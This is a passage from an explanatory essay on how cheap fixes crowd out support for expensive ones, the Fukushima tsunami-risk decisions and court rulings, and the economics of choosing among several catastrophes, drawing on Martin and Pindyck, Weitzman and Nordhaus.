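Participants made these choices about imaginary policies within a few minutes, and would not have to pay the tax as a result. The 15-point fall is in stated support, not in the probability that a legislature passes a tax, so it can't simply be used as *d* in the formula.

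### The feeling of having done enough

People who have already taken cheap measures may also become less willing to support larger ones. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity, which Seth Werfel used for the experiments in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). He surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan on whether the government should raise taxes on carbon emissions. Half of them also received a checklist for marking the ways they saved energy at home. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that those who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax increase.

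Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, which suggests that an easy measure has to seem like real progress before it displaces a larger one. But the progress could be slight, since people who ticked a box agreeing that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. This effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment.

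Werfel argues that the checklist lowered support for the tax by making people feel they had done enough. He also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, but the results were inconclusive. Because the experiment randomised only a reminder of past actions, it shows that thinking about one's efforts can lower support for a tax. It did not test whether making those efforts has the same effect.

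The psychologist Elke Weber had noticed something similar much earlier, in surveys of Illinois farmers. Some wanted a government policy to deal with climate change, others would have changed how they farmed, and others saw ways to adapt financially. None of them thought the problem might need several responses at once. Weber called this the single-action bias, in which people made anxious by a threat do one thing that relieves the anxiety and then lose the motivation to do more.

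The surveys are weak evidence for that explanation. A farmer who names only one response may think it is enough, and a survey can't show that relief from anxiety was the cause. Later studies have had mixed results on whether small actions reduce worry at all. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier study in which small actions reduced worry and another in which people who ate less red meat for environmental reasons became more concerned about the climate. A general bias towards a single action also fits poorly with the one-way effect in the carbon tax experiments, because it should have made people less keen on the nudge once they had chosen the tax.

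### Replications and null results

Several later experiments found crowding out. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, pensions and public health. People who had read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, proposed more such policies than people who had read about taxes and mandates, and were more likely to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that campaigns for reform. The donations are better evidence than survey answers because they involved a real choice.

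In New Zealand, Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture and affected their support for biodiversity policy less. Like the result of the pension nudge, this suggests that a cheap measure mainly displaces larger measures against the same problem.

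Loewenstein co-wrote the carbon tax experiments and *Costly Distractions*. He and Nick Chater also wrote *The i-frame and the s-frame*, which argues that behavioural scientists' focus on individuals has drawn support away from regulation and taxes, and that companies opposed to regulation have long encouraged that focus. The Japanese and New Zealand experiments matter all the more because other researchers ran them.

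The evidence on the other side is at least as extensive. Much of it concerns spillover, the effect of one environmentally friendly behaviour on another. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies. Taking up one behaviour made people slightly more willing to take up another, by 0.17 standard deviations, but had almost no effect on what they then did (−0.03) or on their support for policy (−0.01). The effect on policy support is equivalent to a drop of about half a percentage point, a thirtieth of the effect in the carbon tax experiments.

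In *More green than gray?*, Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) updated the analysis with 38 studies and 26,613 people. They estimated the spillover effect on behaviour at 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.16, and found strong support for there being no effect. They did not look at support for policy.

These averages count against the broad claim that doing something small generally makes people less willing to do more, but they don't refute the carbon tax experiments, which tested a different situation. In most spillover studies, someone who has begun saving energy gets the chance to save water too. In the carbon tax experiments, people compared two policies for the same problem, one of which would cost them money. That is closer to the position of an organisation with a list of fixes.

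Ghasemi and colleagues tested more directly whether lifestyle changes crowd out support for government policy, and found no evidence that they do. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate measures. Each person saw eight lifestyle changes and two government policies, the reverse, or five of each. In the second experiment, 624 Australian adults rated only lifestyle changes, only government policies, or took a science quiz instead. These variations had no detectable effect on how strongly people supported government policy, whom they held responsible, or whether they thought lifestyle changes made government policies less necessary.

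With about 200 people in each group, the second experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.30 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.10. The groups in the first experiment were half that size, so it was less sensitive. People in both experiments rated measures rather than choosing which to adopt, which may be why nobody treated the cheap measures as a way to avoid the expensive ones. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less inclined than Americans or Japanese to see the two kinds of measure as competing.

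*Moderating spillover*, which Weber co-wrote in 2021, found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry. When people also thought about how their past actions reflected their values, the effect disappeared and even reversed. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, accordingly recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

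Few studies have followed people long enough to see whether crowding out lasts. The best evidence comes from *Personal climate actions do not crowd out collective action and policy support* (Ghasemi, Paas and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,778 Australians every year from 2021 to 2024. People who did more at home also supported climate policy more. But when someone did more in one year, their support for policy was neither higher nor lower the next, and no effect built up over several years (*Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?*, Anthropocene Magazine, 2026). The researchers did not assign people to take these actions, so other changes in people's lives could have hidden a small effect.

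A cheap measure can reduce stated support for an expensive one by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when people weigh the two together, would have to pay for the expensive one, and haven't been told how little the cheap one achieves. In other settings the effect is usually close to zero. There is no good evidence that the effect lasts beyond the survey. An organisation that wants to avoid it can state how much risk the cheap fix will leave, which costs almost nothing.

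### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

Courts have examined in unusual detail how executives acted in one case where the fix was expensive and the event was rare, which surveys can't show. In 2002, a Japanese government research body published a long-term earthquake assessment that implied a risk of very large tsunamis along the coast where the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2008, TEPCO used the assessment to estimate that a tsunami there could reach about 15.7 metres, well above the ground under the reactors. Its executives asked for further study of the estimate and did not build new defences. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

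In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) for decommissioning, decontamination and compensation for victims, in a case brought by 48 shareholders (Fortune, 2022). The court considered the 2002 assessment credible and held that the danger of a catastrophe gave the executives a heightened duty of care. The law professor Hamabe agrees with the judgment in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. He argues that the executives knew about the risk and sought other expert opinions that would justify delay and save money. CNIC's *News Watch*, the bulletin of a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, adds that they put off measures their own employees had requested.

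A break-even calculation shows why the decision looks so poor in hindsight. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate protection would have cost 50 billion yen. Against a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, it would have paid for itself if it lowered the probability of the disaster by about 0.38 percentage points in total over ten more years of operation. That is equivalent to preventing a flood that happens about once in 2,700 years.

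The other reading is that nobody could say whether such a flood was that likely. In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the damages order because it found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court cited disagreement among seismologists and noted that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted the 2002 assessment. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two former executives on criminal charges of professional negligence for a similar reason. The shareholders have appealed the High Court's decision to the Supreme Court.

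A criminal court needs stronger proof than a civil one, so an acquittal does not show that the decision was sensible. But the High Court was deciding a civil case, and the two civil courts disagreed about how much weight the same assessment deserved. Their disagreement was mostly about the probability of the event.

Further study can be a reasonable response to that kind of uncertainty, as it was for Boehm's satellite team, whose prototype took ten weeks. At Fukushima, the delay lasted for years while the plant kept running. Each year of waiting carried an expected loss of about 13 billion yen if the yearly probability of the flood was 1 in 1,000, but only about 130 million yen if it was 1 in 100,000. More research could easily have been worth the smaller loss. Both readings can be partly true, because executives who want to avoid an expense have a reason to find an estimate unconvincing.

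TEPCO chose a study rather than a cheap safeguard, so the case does not show a cheap safeguard displacing an expensive one. The study may have made the executives feel they had dealt with the problem, which would fit the single-action bias, but they may instead have genuinely doubted the science or wanted to save money, and a single case can't show which. It also can't show how often companies make this mistake. Courts examined the decision because the tsunami came, and they have no reason to examine a company that ignored a similar warning and was lucky, or one that paid for a wall it never needed.

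### Whether cheaper defences would have worked

A single case is better suited to the physical question of whether something cheaper than a sea wall would have prevented the meltdowns. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have put an emergency power source on higher ground, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). The District Court thought making the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight might well have been enough.

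In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable for failing to make TEPCO act. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed around the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, arguing in part that watertight buildings could have limited the damage. Lower courts have followed the majority. In September 2026, an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to compensate some evacuees but rejected their claims against the government, holding that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident (张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

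If the majority was right about the wall and Miura was right about the doors, the doors would have worked better than the wall as well as costing less. A wall has to be high enough and in the right place, so its design depends on the estimate that the experts disputed. Watertight doors protect the equipment whichever direction the water comes from. TEPCO could also have installed them while it waited for the study, which would have made the wait less dangerous.

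The flood's effect on the plant's generators supports part of this argument. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, neither of which melted down. The air-cooled generators for reactors 2 and 4 also escaped the water, but they were useless because the flood had disabled the electrical panels that should have carried their power. Moving generators uphill would therefore have done little unless TEPCO had also protected the panels.

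## Which catastrophes should be averted when there are several?

A society can usually compare a fix's benefit with its cost without considering what else it plans to buy. The locks on two doors were an exception, because each lock changed how much the other achieved. Fixes for catastrophes can be an exception even when each affects only its own catastrophe, because each is large enough to change how well off everyone is. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society may then be right to leave a catastrophe alone, even if averting only that one would be worth the price.

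### Benefits and costs as shares of consumption

Martin and Pindyck measure willingness to pay and cost as shares of consumption, the goods and services that people use. Willingness to pay, *w*, is the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and in every later year, to avert a catastrophe. The cost, τ, is the permanent tax on consumption that would raise just enough money to avert it. If there were only one catastrophe, the ordinary rule would be to avert it when *w* is greater than τ.

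How much society would pay depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, η, which is usually between 2 and 5 in studies of finance and the wider economy. When η is 2, the welfare from consuming *C* is −1 ÷ *C*. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers welfare from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers welfare to −4, so the second halving does twice as much harm as the first.

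### Two catastrophes that each pass the test

Suppose consumption is 1 today and two catastrophes will strike on the same future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, and averting each takes 35% of consumption both today and on that date. With η at 2 and no discounting, total welfare is as follows.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
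| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remains, because consuming 0.6 today and 0.3 later gives the same welfare, −5, as averting neither. Each fix costs 35%, so each passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, but averting both is worse than averting only one.

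Averting one catastrophe makes the other less harmful. If only one strikes, it cuts consumption from 1 to 0.5. If both strike, the second cuts consumption from 0.5 to 0.25, which hurts more. Once society has averted one catastrophe, it would therefore pay only 33% to avert the other, less than the 35% it would cost. For the same reason, it would pay 60% to avert both, not 80%. Economists call the danger from other catastrophes background risk, and here it raises willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe from 33% to 40%.

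Even if the first fix were free, society would pay only 33% of its consumption for the second, because in this model it will give up the same share whether it is rich or poor. The tax it already pays for the first fix is therefore not the reason the second is ruled out.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, consumption grows steadily and catastrophes arrive at random. Each kind has its own average frequency and can happen more than once, and each occurrence permanently lowers consumption by some share. To compare sets of fixes, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay and cost into units of welfare:

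*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − η) − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1.

When η is 2, *B* is *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) and *K* is τ ÷ (1 − τ). A willingness to pay of 50% gives a *B* of 1, and a cost of 20% gives a *K* of 0.25.

The benefits *B* add up across catastrophes. When η is above 1, expected welfare over all future years is

−1 ÷ [(η − 1) × *D*],

where *D* is the rate at which society discounts the future, adjusted for growth and risk. Each kind of catastrophe lowers *D* by its own amount *a*, which is larger for frequent and severe catastrophes. Averting catastrophes 1 and 2 raises *D* by *a*₁ + *a*₂, which multiplies it by 1 + *a*₁ ÷ *D* + *a*₂ ÷ *D*. Each of these fractions is the *B* for that catastrophe.

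The costs multiply, because each tax takes a share of what the others leave. A 20% tax leaves 80% of consumption, and a further 10% tax leaves 72%. Each tax multiplies the welfare figure, which is negative, by 1 + *K*. Society should therefore choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Doing nothing scores 1. When η is 2, a score of 1.4 means society is as well off as if it had 40% more consumption forever. The two-period example doesn't fit the formula exactly, because its two catastrophes strike at the same moment.

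The formula shows how much harder it is for a second fix to pass. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 as well raises the score when

(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂) ÷ [(1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)] > (1 + *B*₁) ÷ (1 + *K*₁).

Multiplying both sides by (1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂) and simplifying gives

*B*₂ ÷ *K*₂ > 1 + *B*₁.

On its own, catastrophe 2 would need a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1. The required ratio rises with the benefit of the first fix but does not depend on that fix's cost, as in the two-period example.

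The hurdle can be very high. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3, and society would pay 60% of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20% to avert another, when each is judged separately. Averting the second costs 10% of consumption, which gives a ratio of *B* to *K* of 2.4. But *B*₁ is 5.25, so the hurdle is 6.25. After averting the first catastrophe, society would pay only about 4% to avert the second, which is less than the 10% cost.

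### Starting with the worst

Martin and Pindyck use an example with three catastrophes to show that averting the worst one first and then deciding about the others can go wrong. With η at 2, society would pay up to 50% of consumption to avert the large catastrophe, and averting it costs 33%. Society would pay up to 37.5% to avert either of the two smaller ones, and averting each costs 20%. The large one therefore has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, and each smaller one has a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25.

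| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 1.41 |

The best plan is to avert the two smaller catastrophes and accept the risk of the large one, even though society should choose the large one if it could avert only one. A society that began by averting the large one would then avert one of the smaller ones and stop, because averting the other as well would lower the score from 1.39 to 1.37. This mistake would cost it about 1.5% of consumption forever.

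Ranking by the ratio of *B* to *K* gives the best plan here. The ratio is 2.4 for each of the smaller catastrophes and 2 for the large one. After society averts both smaller ones, the hurdle is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, which is higher than the large one's ratio.

### Starting with the best ratio

The ratio of *B* to *K* can also mislead. Suppose a large catastrophe has a *B* of 5 and a *K* of 2, and a small one has a *B* of 0.3 and a *K* of 0.1. The small one has the better ratio, 3 compared with 2.5. Averting it alone scores 1.3 ÷ 1.1 = 1.18, and adding the large one raises the score to 6.3 ÷ 3.3 = 1.91. Averting only the large one scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2.00. A society that followed the ratio would start with the small one and then avert both, although it would do better to avert only the large one.

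Part of the trouble comes from dividing by *K*. Costs multiply, so their logarithms add, and the proper counterpart of reduction per unit cost is therefore *B* ÷ log(1 + *K*), using natural logarithms. This measure ranks the two catastrophes correctly, with 4.6 for the large one and 3.1 for the small one.

Even ranking by the corrected ratio can lead to the wrong choice when society must avert a catastrophe completely or not at all. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, one catastrophe has a *B* of 8 and a *K* of 0.4, and another has a *B* of 36 and a *K* of 4. The first has the better ratio on either measure. But averting only the second scores 7.4, while averting only the first, or both, scores 6.4.

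If society can pay to make a catastrophe less frequent instead of eliminating it, the better plan is to avert the cheaper one completely and cut the frequency of the other by 37%, which scores about 8.8. This assumes that reducing a risk in several steps costs the same as reducing it all at once. As with ordinary budgets, ranking by ratio works when society can buy part of a fix but can fail otherwise.

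For indivisible fixes, the only sure method is to check every combination, and seven catastrophes have 128. Martin and Pindyck prove results that shorten the search. Society should never avert a catastrophe if the cost (τ) is at least as high as society's willingness to pay to avert it (*w*). If one catastrophe has both the highest willingness to pay and the lowest cost, and averting it is worth more than it costs, society should always avert it. If risk aversion is high enough, society should avert only the catastrophe with the largest value of (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − *w*), because any further tax would reduce welfare too much.

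### Many small catastrophes against one large one

Small catastrophes cause the same problem when there are enough of them. Suppose society faces a large number of identical ones, and would pay 2% of consumption to avert each at a cost of 1.5%. The ordinary rule says to avert them all, but a hundred such taxes would take 78% of consumption. Averting *m* of them scores

(1 + *mB*) ÷ (1 + *K*)^*m*,

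which is highest when *m* = 1 ÷ log(1 + *K*) − 1 ÷ *B*. Society should avert about 17 of them if η is 2, and only 6 if η is 4.

Small catastrophes that are cheap to avert can also crowd out a large one. Writing *b* and *k* for the benefit and cost of each small one, Martin and Pindyck show that society should avert the large one only if

*B* ÷ log(1 + *K*) > *b* ÷ log(1 + *k*).

Suppose η is 4, and averting each small catastrophe is worth 1% of consumption and costs 0.5%. Averting a large catastrophe at a cost of 10% would then have to be worth more than 15%. If averting each small one cost 0.25% instead, that threshold would rise to 24%.

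This differs from the crowding out in the carbon tax experiments, where many people overestimated the cheap measure. Here everyone knows exactly what each fix achieves, and the cheap ones displace the expensive one because they are better value. This is the strongest argument for cheap fixes in Martin and Pindyck's work, but it requires a great many of them. Without the large catastrophe, society would avert about 34 small ones in the first case and 100 in the second, while Martin and Pindyck's list of real catastrophes contains only seven.

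### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck collected rough figures for these seven catastrophes, converting deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. The table shows how often each would happen, how much it would lower consumption on average, what averting it would cost, and what society would pay to avert it.

| Catastrophe | About once in | Average fall in consumption | Cost | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
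|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
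| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

At both levels of risk aversion, averting any one of the seven catastrophes in this table is worth more than it costs, but society should not avert all seven. At the higher level, the amounts society would pay to avert each one separately add up to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to avert all seven.

Climate catastrophe overtakes bioterrorism in the ranking as risk aversion (η) rises. Society would pay almost the same to avert either when η is 2, but more than twice as much to avert climate catastrophe when η is 4. In these figures, a climate catastrophe is one-tenth as likely as bioterrorism but far more severe, and a risk-averse society cares most about severe losses.

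On the same figures, a society that can deal with only one catastrophe would choose earthquakes under cost-first ranking and climate under impact-first ranking. The pandemic has the best ratio of benefit to cost. The table below gives the gain from each choice, expressed as the permanent rise in consumption that would be equally good.

| Rule | Catastrophe averted | Gain, η = 2 | Gain, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
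| Cheapest first | Earthquakes | 0.1% | 1% |
| Most severe first | Climate catastrophe | 0.8% | 17% |
| Best ratio first | Major pandemic | 17% | 42% |

A society that works down the list by ratio, raising the hurdle after each fix, arrives at Martin and Pindyck's best set in both cases. When η is 2, for example, the hurdle after five fixes is 1.45, which is above the ratios for climate (1.2) and earthquakes (1.1). The cases where the ratio fails involve much larger projects than any in the table.

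Averting too many catastrophes is also a much smaller mistake here than averting none. When η is 2, the best five fixes are as good as a 28% rise in consumption, and all seven are as good as a 27% rise. Ignoring how the fixes interact therefore loses society about 1% of consumption, which is still a great deal of money.

These results depend on inputs that Martin and Pindyck call speculative. They found no estimate of what it would cost to avert a pandemic, so the 2% is a guess. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate that implied an attack about every 14 years with others that implied one every 200 years. The figures for natural disasters are based on records from 196 countries, but only the very largest disasters had a statistically clear effect on output. The pandemic result is the most robust, since every best set they report, across different levels of risk aversion and discounting,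 includes averting a pandemic.

### Catastrophes that kill people

A pandemic may kill many people and leave the survivors' consumption almost unchanged, so *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) counts deaths directly. It relies on studies of how much people pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or accept for a slightly higher one, such as the extra wages for a dangerous job. These studies typically put the value of a life at about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. If η is 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

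They consider pandemics together with severe economic slumps. In the milder of two scenarios, a pandemic occurs about once every 50 years and kills 4% of people on average, and a slump occurs about once every 13 years and lowers consumption by 12%. With η at 3, society would pay about 10% of consumption to end pandemics and about 23% to end slumps. About 40% of what society would pay to end pandemics is due to the background risk of slumps.

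The formula in which benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds once deaths count, because a pandemic divides people into the living and the dead, with different levels of welfare, so society has to calculate welfare separately for each combination of fixes. The fixes still reduce each other's value. If the two catastrophes did not interact, willingness to pay to end both would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.77), or about 31%. Martin and Pindyck prove that the true figure is always lower.

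Even without background risk, they estimate that Americans would have paid around $1 trillion a year to end pandemics. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was about $8 billion in 2018. The comparison is imperfect, since the agency has other work and no budget could eliminate pandemics. Values of life based on small risks also give implausible totals for a whole population, such as about $3,000 trillion for Americans, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. But even if a life were valued at only two or three times lifetime consumption, society would still pay 4% to 9% of consumption, so the case for spending much more than $8 billion doesn't depend on the high value.

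### Spreading the effort over time

These models assume that society decides once and pays the same tax forever. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, let society adjust its efforts over time. In their model, the chance of each catastrophe depends on something that builds up, such as a pollutant, which society can reduce gradually. They find that the threats still interact, but a second threat can either raise or lower the best level of effort against the first.

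In one example, society faces a mild threat and another that is ten times as damaging. If it faced only the mild threat, it should eventually spend 40% of its income on reducing it. If it faced only the severe one, it should spend 50%, which is enough to eliminate it. When it faces both, it should still spend 50% on the severe threat but only 30% on the mild one. No real society would spend 80% of its income this way, so the example illustrates the mechanism without estimating its size. It supports addressing the worst threat first, because facing both reduces spending only on the mild one.

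When society faces a second threat identical to the first, whether it does more or less about each depends on how damaging they are. If the damage is low, society spends little on prevention and can easily afford more, so it does more about each. If the damage is high, society is already giving up much of its consumption, so it does less about each.

### When the ordinary rule still works

The interaction disappears if η is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility. A 10% loss of consumption then lowers welfare by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so the other catastrophes don't affect the decision about each one. Martin and Pindyck prove that society should then avert every catastrophe for which *w* is greater than τ. This ordinary rule also applies if both benefits and costs change how fast consumption grows, instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck consider a tax on the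 level more realistic, but someone who expects safety measures to slow growth has reason to disagree.

In most decisions, the projects are too small for the interaction between them to matter. If all the *B*s and *K*s in the example of three catastrophes were a tenth as large, averting all three would score 1.11 and averting only the two smaller ones 1.07, so the ordinary rule would be right. A flood defence worth 0.01% of a country's consumption raises the hurdle for other projects by only about 0.01%. An agency choosing among local projects can therefore ignore the interaction, unless the projects together take a noticeable share of the country's income.

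Spending on AI safety could be large enough to affect which other catastrophes are worth averting. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. If society was willing to pay 10% of its consumption for such a programme and η was 2, running it would raise the hurdle for every other catastrophe from 1 to 1.11. The fixes for pandemics, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms in the table would clear that hurdle easily, but the fix for earthquakes, with a ratio of about 1.13, would only just clear it.

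## Should a very unlikely but very severe risk be addressed whatever the cost?

Society would give up only part of its consumption to avert even the worst of Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes. Several arguments in economics and philosophy suggest that there is no such limit when the possible loss is large enough, so severity alone should determine whether a risk is addressed.

A fix might cost $10 billion and remove a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone on Earth dies. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure used in the United States, the loss would be $80,000 trillion and the expected loss would be $80 million. The fix costs 125 times the expected loss, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test.

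### How an expected loss can have no limit

The best-known economic argument is the dismal theorem, which Weitzman (2009) proves in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* for catastrophes with no known upper limit. Worse outcomes are less likely but do more harm. If the harm grows fast enough relative to the fall in probability, the expected loss is infinite.

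Suppose risk aversion (η) is 2, so that the welfare from consuming *C* is −1 ÷ *C*, as in Martin and Pindyck's model. The table compares two sets of probabilities for a collapse in consumption from its present level of 1. Each contribution is the probability of a collapse multiplied by the resulting loss of welfare.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of welfare | Probability, falling quickly | Contribution | Probability, falling slowly | Contribution |
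|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.001% | 0.10 |

When the probabilities fall quickly, the contributions add up to about 0.1 however far the table continues. When they fall slowly, every further row adds another 0.1, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

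Weitzman argues that fat tails should generally be expected because people never know exactly how widely outcomes can vary. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and an outcome six or more units below the average would be a catastrophe. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in a billion. If it is 3, the chance is about one in 44. Someone who is 99% sure that the standard deviation is 1, but sees a 1% chance that it is 3, should put the chance of a catastrophe at about one in 4,400, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3.

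In Weitzman's model, the bell curve describes the logarithm of future consumption, and people estimate its spread from past observations. Allowing for every possible spread turns the bell curve into a distribution with fatter tails. If *x* is how far the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises in proportion to e^(η*x*), while the probability falls in proportion to 1 ÷ *x*^*m*. Their product is

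e^(η*x*) ÷ *x*^*m*,

which eventually grows without limit whatever the value of *m*. More observations make *m* larger, which postpones the growth but can't prevent it. Society would then give up almost any amount today to be sure of a little more consumption in the worst futures.

Data on ordinary outcomes are a poor guide to how likely extreme ones are. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits two probability curves to estimates of how much the world would eventually warm if greenhouse gases doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For warming of at least 10°C, the thin-tailed curve gives a chance of 7 in 10 million, while the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4%, 20,000 times higher.

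### The assumptions behind the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its present level is proportional to *c*^*a*, so that a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. The expected loss of welfare is then infinite only if

η ≥ 1 + *a*.

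In the table, *a* is 2 for the probabilities that fall quickly and 1 for those that fall slowly. When η is 2, only the probabilities that fall slowly meet the condition.

To estimate *a*, Nordhaus collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at falls of more than 15% over ten years, mostly caused by wars, revolutions and swings in commodity prices. He estimated *a* at about 4.2 for all these disasters and about 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concludes that η would have to be at least 4, which he thinks is higher than people's normal risk aversion.

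This is only partly reassuring, because the figure for the worst disasters lowers the threshold to 3.4, which is within the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck describe as usual for η. The disaster figure is very uncertain, since the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to global ones, because a ruined country can get help from abroad.

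Nordhaus's objection to the theorem's treatment of harm is stronger. The theorem requires welfare to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the probability of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

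There may also be a physical limit to warming. Nordhaus calculates from ice-core records that doubling greenhouse gases could not warm the world by more than about 12°C. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature doesn't usefully limit harm. In a standard climate model, 12°C of warming causes damage equal to 26% of output. But research he cites found that at 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could at times kill a person within about six hours.

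Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no fix can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect the choice of fix, however bad they are. If a fix halves the chance of an infinite expected loss, the expected loss is still infinite, so the theorem gives no finite value for ranking that fix against others.

In his 2011 article, Weitzman accepts that society "would not pay an infinite amount" and calls infinity a "side show". He is more concerned that any finite answer depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the tail of the probability distribution. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested this by putting fat-tailed distributions into a climate model. Its welfare estimates did depend strongly on the tail, but under some plausible assumptions they also depended on how much society discounts the future. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application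 to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Both Weitzman and Nordhaus want analysts to study extreme outcomes, and neither recommends spending without limit.

### Judging each option by its worst case

People who don't trust any of the probabilities can use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the test case, the worst outcome with the fix is losing $10 billion, and the worst outcome without it is that everyone dies, so a society that follows maximin buys the fix. It would still do so if the fix cost $10 trillion, or if the chance of everyone dying were one in a billion billion.

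The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by the maximin rule. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so a person who follows maximin must take the New York job.

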